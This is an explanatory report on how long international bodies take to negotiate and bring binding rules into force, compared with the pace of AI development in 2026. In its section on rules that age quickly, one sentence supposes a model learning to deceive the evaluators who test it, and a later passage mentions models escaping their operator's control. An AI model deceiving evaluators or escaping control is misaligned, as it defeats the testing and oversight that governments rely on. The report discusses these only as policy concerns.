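The talks on a treaty against plastic pollution began faster. The UN Environment Assembly, which is open to all UN members, authorised them in March 2022, and the first session opened that November. The negotiators had a two-year timetable but had not settled how they would make decisions if they could not reach consensus.

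The draft rules of procedure for the UN plastics treaty talks allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. At the second session, in Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia, Russia and several other states objected to that rule, and the argument took up most of the first two days of a five-day meeting. Delegates moved on only after recording their disagreement. In practice this left every state free to contest a vote, and the talks have continued by consensus. Starting before the rules were settled saved time in 2022, but the dispute later took up time meant for negotiating the treaty.

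The states negotiating a plastics treaty still have no agreement. Sessions in Busan and Geneva both ended without one (Jendrischik, 2026, *Plastikabkommen*). In February 2026, the states had to repeat a formation step and elect a new chair, the Chilean diplomat Julio Cordano. An informal meeting in Nairobi was due to follow in June (Jennifer D., 2026, *Traité plastique*). By October, Cordano thought a deal was possible at the next negotiating session in March 2027 (CNA, 2026, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*).

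The main dispute is whether the treaty should limit plastic production. About 100 countries want a limit, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose one. Cordano has written a guide for negotiators with optional wording that could exclude production from the treaty, and delegates plan to discuss it in the second week of December 2026. Environmental groups say the guide favours the plastics industry, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. Cordano replies that everybody has to be able to accept the text.

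A voting rule might not have resulted in production limits either, because the 100 or so countries that support them fall well short of two-thirds of the UN's members. The threat of a vote might still have made opponents more willing to compromise, or it might have led them to leave the talks.

### What the time buys and how to save some of it

The way a group is formed gives governments reasons to trust it before they know what it will conclude. The British representative told the General Assembly that trust in the AI panel would depend on its independence and scientific rigour, and asked the panel's members to publish their procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements. The open call also gave the UN a much wider choice of experts than nominations from a few governments could have. The panel has 19 women and 21 men and includes members from all five regions.

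The results are mixed. Oweke points out that four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies, although governments wanted the panel to be independent of the industry. 17 months of preparation also did not win over the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Regional balance gives more countries a reason to accept a group's findings, but it alone cannot persuade a government that objects to the group's existence.

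A standing secretariat saves time because nobody has to create an office first. The resolution that created the AI panel provided no new budget and required the UN to use existing resources and voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund helped pay for the work. The panel's report lists 21 people in its secretariat, including nine rapporteurs borrowed from other parts of the UN. This arrangement was quick to set up, but it makes the panel dependent on donors and on agencies that have their own interests in AI.

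A ready draft can also save time. The AI facilitators took more than four months from their appointment to publish a first text, and a group of states that arrived with a draft could have saved much of that time. But the cybercrime committee had competing drafts from Russia and the United States at its organisational session, so each side already had a text to defend and found the other's unacceptable.

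Adopting existing rules of procedure saves time if states accept the voting rule in them. The cybercrime committee could have used the General Assembly's rules unchanged, but its members spent months arguing because those rules would have allowed decisions by simple majority. A mandate for the testing rule could prevent a similar argument later by fixing the voting rule, the number of posts for each region and the secretariat. States would then have to settle these questions before they passed the mandate, so some of the delay would come earlier.

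A small group can skip many of these steps, as the G7 did when it produced its voluntary Hiroshima code within about five months of starting work in 2023. A broad body can skip some too if it uses an existing process. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue already have authority to consult governments on shared priorities for AI governance, so states could start discussing the framework that Guterres requested in Bridgetown without creating another group. They would still need a mandate to negotiate a binding testing rule.

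## How long do binding rules take, and how far does AI move meanwhile?

Forming a group is only the first part of the delay before a rule binds anyone. A 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents came into force six months after the Chernobyl disaster. The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement is still not in force five years after its mandate, nor is the Council of Europe's AI convention after seven.

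### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the World Health Organization's member states, authorised negotiations for a pandemic agreement on 1 December 2021 and wanted a text by May 2024. Negotiators missed that deadline. According to the WHO, the Assembly adopted a legally binding agreement on 20 May 2025, almost three and a half years after authorising the negotiations.

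States got that far by postponing the hardest subject, which is how countries will share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that result. The Assembly's resolution, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), set up a working group to draft an annex on this by May 2026. No state can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, as PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, explains.

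The working group first met in July 2025 and had to adopt working methods before it could negotiate. On 1 May 2026 its members agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026), and the Assembly gave them up to another year. In September they were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". According to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, an account for the advocacy group Third World Network (Ramakrishnan, 2026), some delegations saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake.

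After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes described considerable progress on both pathogen access and benefit sharing, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Governments now aim to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

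Sixty states must then ratify. If states took three years on average, as in the earlier example, the 60th of about 190 ratifications would come after 1.1 years. The agreement would enter into force in the summer of 2028, more than six and a half years after the mandate. That assumes the Assembly adopts the annex on time, but negotiators have already missed two deadlines.

The United States took no part in the final negotiations on the main text, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Even without that possible objector, the remaining governments could not finish the annex in a year.

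### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. In May 2019 its members' foreign ministers agreed that AI was developing so fast that the organisation should explore a legal framework, according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence* (2019). A committee began work that September, but only to study whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. A second committee took over in 2022 and drafted the text. The organisation's 46 members negotiated with 11 other states and the European Union, so the group was little more than half the size of a body of a hundred states.

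The Council of Europe (2024) opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024, after its ministers had adopted the text in May. The convention needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait.

By late November 2026 the convention had two ratifications, from the EU on 15 May and from Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). Only Bosnia's counts towards the three required from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member state. If three more signatories ratified in December 2026, including two member states, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, more than seven and a half years after the first committee started work.

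Signatures came more easily. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed in June: 20 states and the EU, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that ten of them signed on the first day. If each of those ten had taken three years on average to ratify, five ratifications would have arrived in just under two years. But a low threshold saves little time when governments are in no hurry, and after more than two years only two of the 21 signatories have ratified.

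The requirement for member-state ratifications is also harder to meet than it looks. All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, but none has signed separately from the EU. Unless one does, the two missing member-state ratifications must come from the 19 members outside the EU.

### The convention on nuclear accidents

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in the Soviet Union. The Soviet authorities announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which then had more than 110 member states, adopted a convention on early notification at a special session that ended on 26 September. Three states agreed to be bound that same day, and the convention entered into force on 27 October, six months after the accident (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear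 Accident*, 1986).

Chernobyl had shown governments that they needed a rule requiring states to report nuclear accidents. By mid-May the Soviet government, which had kept silent in April, supported such a rule, and its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was calling for a system of prompt warnings. In January 1985 the IAEA had already published guidelines on reporting radiation releases that cross borders. Government experts could build on that text, and they finished a draft in four weeks during the summer.

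The IAEA already had lawyers, meeting rooms and a General Conference that could adopt a treaty, so states could skip most of the formation stage. They also asked little of each other. A country that has an accident must promptly tell the IAEA and any states that may be affected what happened, where and when. The convention does not require the country to make its reactors safer or admit inspectors, and the duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons.

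The final clauses also helped the convention gain legal force within months, because a state could bind itself by signature alone and three states were enough to bring it into force. But wide coverage took decades. The United States, which had more reactors than any other country, did not ratify until 1988. The convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

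| | Pandemic Agreement | Council of Europe AI convention | Nuclear notification convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Mandate, 1 December 2021 | First committee, 11 September 2019 | Accident, 26 April 1986 |
| Text adopted | 20 May 2025 | 17 May 2024 | 26 September 1986 |
| Months from start to adoption | 42 | 56 | 5 |
| Months from adoption to legal force | More than 18 so far | More than 30 so far | 1 |
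| States or organisations that must accept | 60 | 5 | 3 |

States could probably copy the 1986 convention if they wanted a duty to report serious AI accidents. The testing rule would be harder, because the governments that host frontier developers would have much more to lose. AI also has no agency like the IAEA, and no accident has yet persuaded the leading states that they need the same rule.

### AI's pace in 2026

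Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The working group on the pandemic annex went more than six weeks between its formal meetings in September and November, so a company can now release several models between two rounds of talks.

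Release counts exaggerate the problem for rule-makers, because a new model may be only a cheaper or slightly better version of the last one. Anthropic published a more informative figure in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude, its model, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February.

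Those six months are as long as the time between the Chernobyl explosion and the convention's entry into force. Suppose states had started negotiating a rule in February for any model that leads more than a tenth of a company's AI research. Claude was far below that level then, but it would have been far above it by the time the rule became binding, even if the negotiators had worked as fast as those in 1986.

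That would not necessarily make the rule outdated, because a threshold is meant to cover the models that cross it. If leading a tenth of the research is dangerous, the rule would start to apply just when states needed it. A threshold fails when harmless models exceed it or dangerous ones stay below it. Fast progress makes both failures more likely, but how likely they are depends on what the threshold measures.

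### Rules that age quickly

Rules that use computing-power thresholds are especially likely to become outdated. They cover any model whose training took more than a fixed number of calculations. Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with fewer calculations, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold.

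Suppose the number of calculations needed for a given ability halves every year, and the threshold is right on the day states adopt it. After one month, the wait in 1986, it would be about 6 per cent too high. After 31 months, roughly the wait since the Council of Europe adopted its convention, it would be six times too high. A developer could then build a model as dangerous as those the rule was meant to cover with only a sixth of the computing that triggers it.

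Lists of tests become outdated in a different way. Once most new models pass a test, it no longer distinguishes the dangerous ones from the rest. Developers may also train on the questions, deliberately or not, which makes a high score less informative. If the testing rule named ten tests of hacking ability, a company could comply fully while its model learned to deceive the evaluator.

Health negotiators face a similar choice. Ramakrishnan reports that in September the draft annex defined a pathogen with pandemic potential by its ability to keep spreading among people and cause a pandemic emergency. Delegates were still considering whether to add a list of pathogens. With a list, laboratories would know more clearly what to share, but a new virus would not be on it. The general definition would cover a new virus, although governments might argue for weeks about whether the virus met it.

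### Rules that age slowly

A duty to report incidents doesn't depend on how a technology works. The 1986 convention on notification of nuclear accidents applies to any cross-border release of radiation that could affect another state's safety, whatever the reactor's design. A comparable AI rule could require governments to report any incident in which a model caused serious harm abroad or escaped its operator's control. The rule would apply equally to a chatbot and to thousands of agents working together.

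The Council of Europe says it made the convention "essentially technology-neutral" so that it can stand the test of time. The convention defines an AI system as a machine that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. When the first committee started work in 2019, the best language models could write a few plausible paragraphs. The definition covers both those models and the ones that now lead research projects.

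The convention contains a mild form of the testing rule. Governments must have measures that require testing, "where appropriate", before an AI system's first use and after significant modification. Testing again after modification addresses the objection that a single test misses abilities a model gains later. But each government decides when a test is appropriate, and the convention doesn't require the evaluator to be independent. For private companies, governments can either apply the convention's principles directly or take other suitable measures.

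General wording lasts partly because it leaves the difficult decisions to whoever applies it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source and no government reported an accident. The wording of the 1986 convention still fitted the technology after 31 years, but the amounts of ruthenium were small enough that a government could argue they had no significance for another state's safety and so did not have to be reported.

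Even a general duty can become outdated because of a single word, such as "release". The testing rule applies when a company releases a model, which seemed natural when the main danger was customers misusing it. But a company can now use a model for its own research before releasing it, and the rule does not cover that use. The Council of Europe's convention has a similar gap, since it generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. A duty tied to a model's first use, inside or outside the company, would stay relevant for longer.

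Inspection rights stay useful over time if states define them broadly enough. A right to visit named data centres would lose its value when a developer moved its work elsewhere, but a right to examine any model above a certain level of ability would not. The broader right still needs a measure of ability, though, and that measure would quickly go out of date.

A duty to keep AI under human control, which states have also discussed in talks on autonomous weapons, could remain valid as written while the control itself weakened. People supervised Claude's research in both February and August, so a rule requiring human supervision would have fitted both months equally well. But supervising a quarter of a company's research is a different job from supervising less than a hundredth of it. To keep control from weakening, someone would have to keep updating what counts as adequate supervision.

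### Keeping the details out of the treaty

States can put lasting duties in a treaty and leave the numbers to an annex or a technical body, so that they are easier to change. For the testing rule, the annex would contain the threshold and the list of tests. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer uses a version of this method.

The Pandemic Agreement shows how the method can fail. States put the details in an annex but did not let anyone sign until both the annex and the main text were finished, so the annex has delayed the rest. They did this because countries that expect to share pathogens would have lost much of their bargaining power if the agreement had taken effect before other countries promised them anything in return. Governments that host AI developers would probably also hesitate to accept a duty to test before they knew the threshold.

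The details must also be easier to change than the treaty itself. An amendment to the Council of Europe's convention takes effect only 30 days after every party has accepted it. A numerical threshold in such a text would be almost impossible to keep up to date, because one slow parliament could delay each revision. The drafters avoided this problem by not including any thresholds.

### The cost of waiting

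A rule protects nobody until it takes effect, even if its wording is durable. If states authorised talks on the testing rule in January 2027 and moved as slowly as the Council of Europe has, the rule would not bind anyone before the middle of 2034. A general duty to test might still make sense then, but companies would have spent seven years releasing models without any treaty obligation to test them. This gap is a better argument against slow bodies than the claim that their rules arrive out of date, because it applies to rules of every kind.

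The harm from waiting for a treaty depends on what governments do in the meantime. The EU passed its own AI Act in June 2024, before the Council of Europe's convention had opened for signature, and so avoided the delay critics fear, in which governments put off national rules until the treaty is ready. When the EU ratified the convention in 2026, it declared that it would use the Act to apply the convention to companies.

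## Is size the real obstacle, or the interests of a few powerful states?

The pandemic negotiations involved a difficult subject as well as many states, so their delays alone cannot show how much size contributed. Statistical studies suggest that larger groups take longer, although they also tend to attempt more and disagree more. In the talks on autonomous weapons, more than a hundred states decide by consensus, and a few military powers have caused most of the delay. Those powers would belong to almost any smaller group able to control the technology.

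### Comparing many negotiations

In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), the economists Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news reports for the dates on which governments announced each negotiation and the resulting deal, and found an average gap of 28 months. They then used a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate how different factors change the chance that talks still under way will finish in the next month.

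The estimated coefficient on the logarithm of the number of partners is −0.642, which means that larger groups finish more slowly. Doubling the number of partners multiplies the chance of finishing in a given month by 2 to the power −0.642, or about 0.64. Other things being equal, 20 countries would be 36 per cent less likely than ten to finish in the next month.

Talks between countries from different regions finished at about half the rate of talks within one region. On these estimates, adding a second region slows a negotiation about as much as nearly tripling the number of partners. Region is only a rough measure of how much governments disagree, but the result suggests that which countries take part can matter as much as how many do.

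The estimated effect of size hardly changed when Moser and Rose controlled for population, income differences, or whether a deal covered services as well as goods. It became much less certain when they controlled for whether one party was itself a trade bloc and whether the European Union or the United States took part. The coefficient fell only to −0.504, but its standard error rose from 0.13 to 0.37, so they could no longer rule out an effect of zero.

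Moser and Rose also found that talks between two parties finished at nearly three times the rate of larger talks. When they included both the number of partners and whether the talks were bilateral in the same model, neither had a clear effect of its own. Two parties may find it much easier to agree than three or more. If so, the study gives little reason to expect seven states to be faster than a hundred.

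The sample contains only agreements that governments signed. If large groups abandon their talks more often than small ones, the estimate understates the effect of size. But governments choose their trading partners and may keep a group small because they already expect its members to agree, which would lead the estimate to overstate the effect of size.

Moser and Rose list the global trade rounds too, but use them only as background because there are so few.

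| Round | Participants | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy, 1949 | 13 | 4 |
| Torquay, 1950–51 | 38 | 7 |
| Geneva, 1955–56 | 26 | 16 |
| Dillon, 1960–62 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy, 1964–67 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo, 1973–79 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay, 1986–94 | 123 | 91 |

The largest GATT rounds were by far the longest, yet 38 countries finished at Torquay in a third of the time that 26 needed for the Dillon round. Early negotiators mostly cut tariffs, while those in the Uruguay Round also dealt with services, patents and farm subsidies. Membership and difficulty rose together, and eight rounds are too few to separate their effects on speed.

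Simonelli (2011) looked beyond trade in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, collecting data on the negotiation of 168 multilateral agreements to test several possible causes of delay, including the number of parties. The main reported finding is that when an international organisation made the first proposal, security talks took longer and talks on other subjects took less time. A draft from the UN Secretariat might therefore speed up negotiations on the testing rule if governments treated the rule as consumer protection, but slow them if governments treated frontier models as a national security matter. However, organisations may step in on security mainly when governments are already stuck, and that alone could explain the longer talks.

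The EU lets researchers follow one institution as it grows. In *Too big to run?*, Hertz and Leuffen (2011) applied Cox models to EU directives, regulations and decisions, allowing conditions to change while a proposal was pending. They argue that each enlargement slows law-making by making decisions harder to organise. But as the EU grew, governments also changed its treaties to extend majority voting and give the European Parliament more power over laws, which makes the effect of new members hard to isolate.

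Heidi Hardt's book *Time to React* (2014) examines a different kind of decision, the response of regional organisations to crises. Hardt argues that informal relations among ambassadors help explain why some organisations act sooner than others. Size could still matter indirectly, since 20 ambassadors can get to know one another more easily than 190.

### Harder subjects and longer commitments

*On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* finds that trade agreements that go further than World Trade Organization rules take significantly longer to negotiate and ratify. Governments that face more political constraints at home also negotiate for longer. Moser and Rose controlled for whether a deal included services but not for how deep its commitments were. If their larger groups also attempted deeper agreements, some of the delay they attribute to size came from the depth of the commitments.

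The planned length of a commitment may matter even more. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) examined a random sample of agreements on different issues and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with an end date and other short-term agreements. A government has more reason to hold out for better terms if it expects to be bound by them indefinitely.

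To agree on the testing rule faster, negotiators could give it an end date instead of reducing the number of members. If the rule lapsed after three years, a government that disliked the capability threshold would have less to lose by accepting it, and the parties would have to revisit the threshold anyway. The time saved might be much less than half, though, because governments may put end dates mainly on agreements they find easy to reach.

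### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, each of which binds only the states that join it. Its parties began discussing lethal autonomous weapons in 2014. At their 2016 review conference, they set up a group of governmental experts open to all parties. The group agreed on some guiding principles in 2018, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. But that November, the parties could not agree to start a formal process towards a legal instrument, according to Arms Control Today's *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW*.

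They failed again at the next review conference, in December 2021. Many countries wanted a ban, but its opponents included the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel (Kahn, *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, 2021). Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed major military powers for preventing what a majority wanted. The Swiss ambassador, Felix Baumann, warned that "the pace of technological development risks overtaking our deliberations" (Cyprus Mail, *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots*, 2021), an argument critics now make about AI treaties.

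In 2023 the parties gave the experts three years to prepare elements of a possible instrument. In November 2025 the parties settled their annual routine business in 31 minutes. They skipped the general debate, fixed the dates of the next year's meetings and adopted a report, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Over a hundred states can evidently reach consensus in half an hour when nobody objects.

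The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. They described autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, and recommended limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross objected that the experts had only confirmed general principles of the law of war and had not agreed on what to prohibit. The final text omitted a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, although the ban had wide support.

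### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties, by then 128, met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with those elements. Their proposals differed in legal force and speed (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026).

| Proposal or decision | Text | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
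| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Text of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American delegation argued that governments could update a non-binding text more easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. Critics of broad bodies make the same argument about AI treaties. But the United States also proposed the slowest timetable and said no one had shown a need for new legal limits, so speed can hardly have been its main concern.

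Russia held up the conference on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. By midweek, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all 98 were parties, they made up about 77 per cent of the membership, well above the two-thirds threshold of 86 states.

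*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave way over the last two days. Løvold supports a treaty, but other reports agree on the outcome. On Thursday evening, the main parts of the compromise were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. A new draft on Friday afternoon proposed a "framework protocol" instead. To win over Russia and the United States, the treaty's supporters then retreated to an ordinary protocol, and later to an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

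At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft text no longer promised a treaty but still authorised delegates to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words too, and they were gone by 3:30. The conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had rejected "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)).

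The result is some progress, since the experts may now draft a full text, when previously they could only list its elements. The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). But the experts must also recommend by consensus whether the text should become a binding protocol, so Russia or the United States can block that recommendation in 2028 as well.

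Three weeks earlier, governments had voted on almost the same question in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee. A resolution calling on the convention's parties to move to negotiations passed by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained. This group was larger, but it decided easily because no state could block a vote. The resolution wasn't binding, though, which probably made it easier to support.

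A smaller group would have saved a lot of time here only by excluding the states whose conduct the rule is supposed to change. If the parties had handed the subject to ten states, including Russia and the United States, and still required consensus, the group would have met the same objections. Without those two, it might have agreed on a ban within months, but the ban would not have bound two of the countries developing these weapons.

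The same convention produced a protocol against blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had used them. The convention had far fewer parties then, so this success could be evidence that small groups reach agreement more easily. But the leading military powers were also willing to give those weapons up. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the protocol.

### Small groups on cyber security

Between 2004 and 2021, the UN convened six small groups of government-appointed experts to agree on how states should behave in cyberspace. All worked by consensus and included the five permanent members of the Security Council, and none could make binding rules.

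The first group, with 15 members, began in 2004 and ended without an agreed report. Groups of the same size agreed on reports in 2010 and 2013, as did a group of 20 in 2015. A group of 25 failed to agree in 2017, but another group of 25 succeeded in 2021. Size can't explain why groups of 15 and 25 each failed once and later succeeded.

In 2017 the group's 25 experts could not agree on whether to state explicitly how the right of self-defence and the laws of war apply to cyber operations. The United States wanted a clear statement, but Cuba objected that this would legitimise military responses to cyber attacks, and Russia and China had similar reservations. Cutting the group to 15 would not have settled the dispute if the United States, Russia and China had kept their seats.

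In July 2025, after years of negotiation, a working group open to every UN member adopted a final report by consensus and agreed to replace itself with a permanent group (Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*). This shows that governments can reach consensus on cyber security among all UN members after failing to reach it in a group of 15. The working group could build on texts that the smaller groups had already agreed, so its success does not prove that a universal body is as fast as a group of 15.

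### Chatham House on the United States and China

If a few powerful states cause most of the delay, faster rule-making may depend on changing their minds. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March 2026 by Chatham House, a research institute in London, argues that only a crisis may make rapid progress politically possible.

Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits, because it hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them through its own laws whenever it likes. China has a different objection. Checking compliance could require outsiders to examine confidential training processes and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to copy it). Chatham House says China cannot accept this, so neither government can currently agree to enforceable rules.

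The claim about the United States is too strong. American law can restrain American companies but not Chinese ones, and a government that feared dangerous Chinese models would gain something from a limit on both countries' companies. That gain may not outweigh the commercial cost, but it gives Washington a possible reason to negotiate.

Whether the claim about China holds depends on the rule. An evaluator can learn a lot about a model's hacking ability by giving it tasks, without receiving a copy of the weights. Under the testing rule, each country could also appoint its own evaluators, but other governments would then have to trust their results, which is the problem outside inspection is meant to solve. Chatham House's argument is therefore more persuasive for strict verification than for binding rules in general.

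Some of the other obstacles it describes would remain in a group of any size. Companies, for example, have far more money and expertise than the people regulating them. The British government gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, while industry estimates put the biggest data centre companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026. Even two governments in full agreement would need evaluators who could understand what the companies had built.

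Chatham House expects governments to act when doing nothing is clearly more politically damaging than coordinating. The convention adopted quickly after Chernobyl fits this well, but it only required states to report accidents. Covid-19 was a much larger crisis, and governments still have no pandemic agreement in force. A crisis can create urgency without settling who has to pay or give something up. It may also pass before negotiations finish.

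The situation has changed only partly since September 2026. Chatham House wrote in March that rivalry between Washington and Beijing had brought discussions on global AI governance to a standstill. The United States has since announced a dialogue on AI with China, but the two governments have not agreed to binding limits. The code of conduct that American executives accepted in September was voluntary, and at the weapons conference in November the United States again preferred a text without legal force.

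In September, 22 leaders called for mandatory testing of frontier models, and 32 states supported them by late November. This is the clearest evidence against Chatham House's earlier argument that middle powers were losing interest in strict rules because they feared losing access to the technology. If that support lasts, most of the resistance to something like the testing rule would come from a few governments, as in the weapons talks.

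### How much delay a smaller membership would remove

Taken at face value, the trade data suggest that smaller groups finish much sooner. With a coefficient of −0.642, cutting a group from 100 members to ten would make it about 4.4 times as likely to finish in any given month. If that chance stayed constant, talks that averaged four years among 100 states would average 11 months among ten. This is close to the best case for the critics. It applies an uncertain estimate to a group far larger than those in most regional trade deals, and assumes that the smaller group differs only in size.

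A more cautious estimate starts with the steps that depend directly on membership. The UN took over 17 months to form its AI panel, while the G7 wrote an entire voluntary code in about five. A small group could probably save around a year by avoiding long arguments over seats, regional balance and procedure. Fewer speeches and side deals during the negotiation might save several more months.

A smaller membership would save little time once a treaty's text is agreed, because it would not make any parliament vote sooner. Even the Council of Europe's AI convention, which needs only five ratifications, is still not in force.

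For the testing rule, the time saved by using a smaller group depends mostly on which states are left out. A group of ten that included the United States and China would still have to resolve their objections to limits and inspection, and might be no faster than the UN on that question. A group without them could move much faster, but its rules would not cover most frontier developers.

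## Can a large body be built to decide quickly?

A treaty with a hundred or more members can be changed without every member's approval. Several organisations with more than 170 members can update binding rules in well under two years because governments agreed in advance to accept some decisions they might not like. Depending on the treaty, a council may decide for all members, silence may count as acceptance, or a vote may bind the states that lost it. One proposal for AI would also let a technical body change the numbers in the rules. Such procedures work best for technical details and are much harder to use when powerful states object to the rule itself.

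### Councils that decide for everyone

An executive council is a smaller group of members that takes decisions for a larger organisation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has about 180 members but leaves most decisions to a Board of Governors with 35. The outgoing board fills 13 seats, mainly with the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. Most board decisions need only a simple majority of the governors present and voting, and no member has a veto. In June 2025 Russia and China voted against finding Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations, but the board adopted the finding by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions.

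An AI council could copy this by guaranteeing seats to the United States and China without giving either a veto. The council could then change the capability threshold in the testing rule even if one of them objected. Persuading them to join on those terms would be difficult.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) lets its council write rules as well as apply them. Its 193 member states elect a council of 36, and under the 1944 Chicago Convention two-thirds of that council, or 24 members, can adopt a technical standard. The standard takes effect within three months of being sent to governments, or later if the council allows more time, unless a majority of all member states (at least 97) register their disapproval.

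ICAO usually takes about two years to turn a first proposal into an adopted standard, because technical panels and governments comment on drafts. It can move much faster when it sees an urgent danger. On 22 February 2016 its council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft because of the risk of fire, and the ban took effect 39 days later.

The UN Security Council has the widest legal reach of the three, because the UN Charter obliges every member state to carry out the Council's decisions. The United Nations' *Voting System* explains that the Council has 15 members and that a decision on substance needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

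On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. The formal meeting lasted three minutes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), because the members had already agreed on the text. Governments had 90 days to report what they had done.

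Many of these duties were already in a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing, but only four states had ratified it by the time of the attacks. The resolution made ratification unnecessary for the duties it covered, although governments still had to pass or amend their own laws.

The Security Council could impose the testing rule in the same way, without a new treaty, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto it. The Council acted quickly in 2001 because all five wanted the resolution.

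### Counting silence as acceptance

Tacit acceptance keeps the whole membership involved but counts a government that doesn't object as having accepted. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, developed the procedure after its older one failed. Changes to the 1960 convention on safety at sea needed formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances to enter into force, according to the IMO's *Conventions*. The IMO put them all into a new convention in 1974.

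Under the 1974 convention, most technical amendments count as accepted after two years unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage do. The IMO's safety committee can shorten the two years to one. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

The change in procedure matters most for governments that have no strong opinion or are slow to act. Suppose 45 of 100 parties accept an amendment, 45 never respond, and ten object. The amendment fails under the old rule, which requires 67 acceptances, but passes under tacit acceptance, where it would take 34 objections to block it.

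The IMO still uses ratification for changes to its own constitution. Its members voted to enlarge the organisation's council in November 1993, but the change did not enter into force until November 2002, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. i-law lists another enlargement, adopted in December 2021, as not yet in force.

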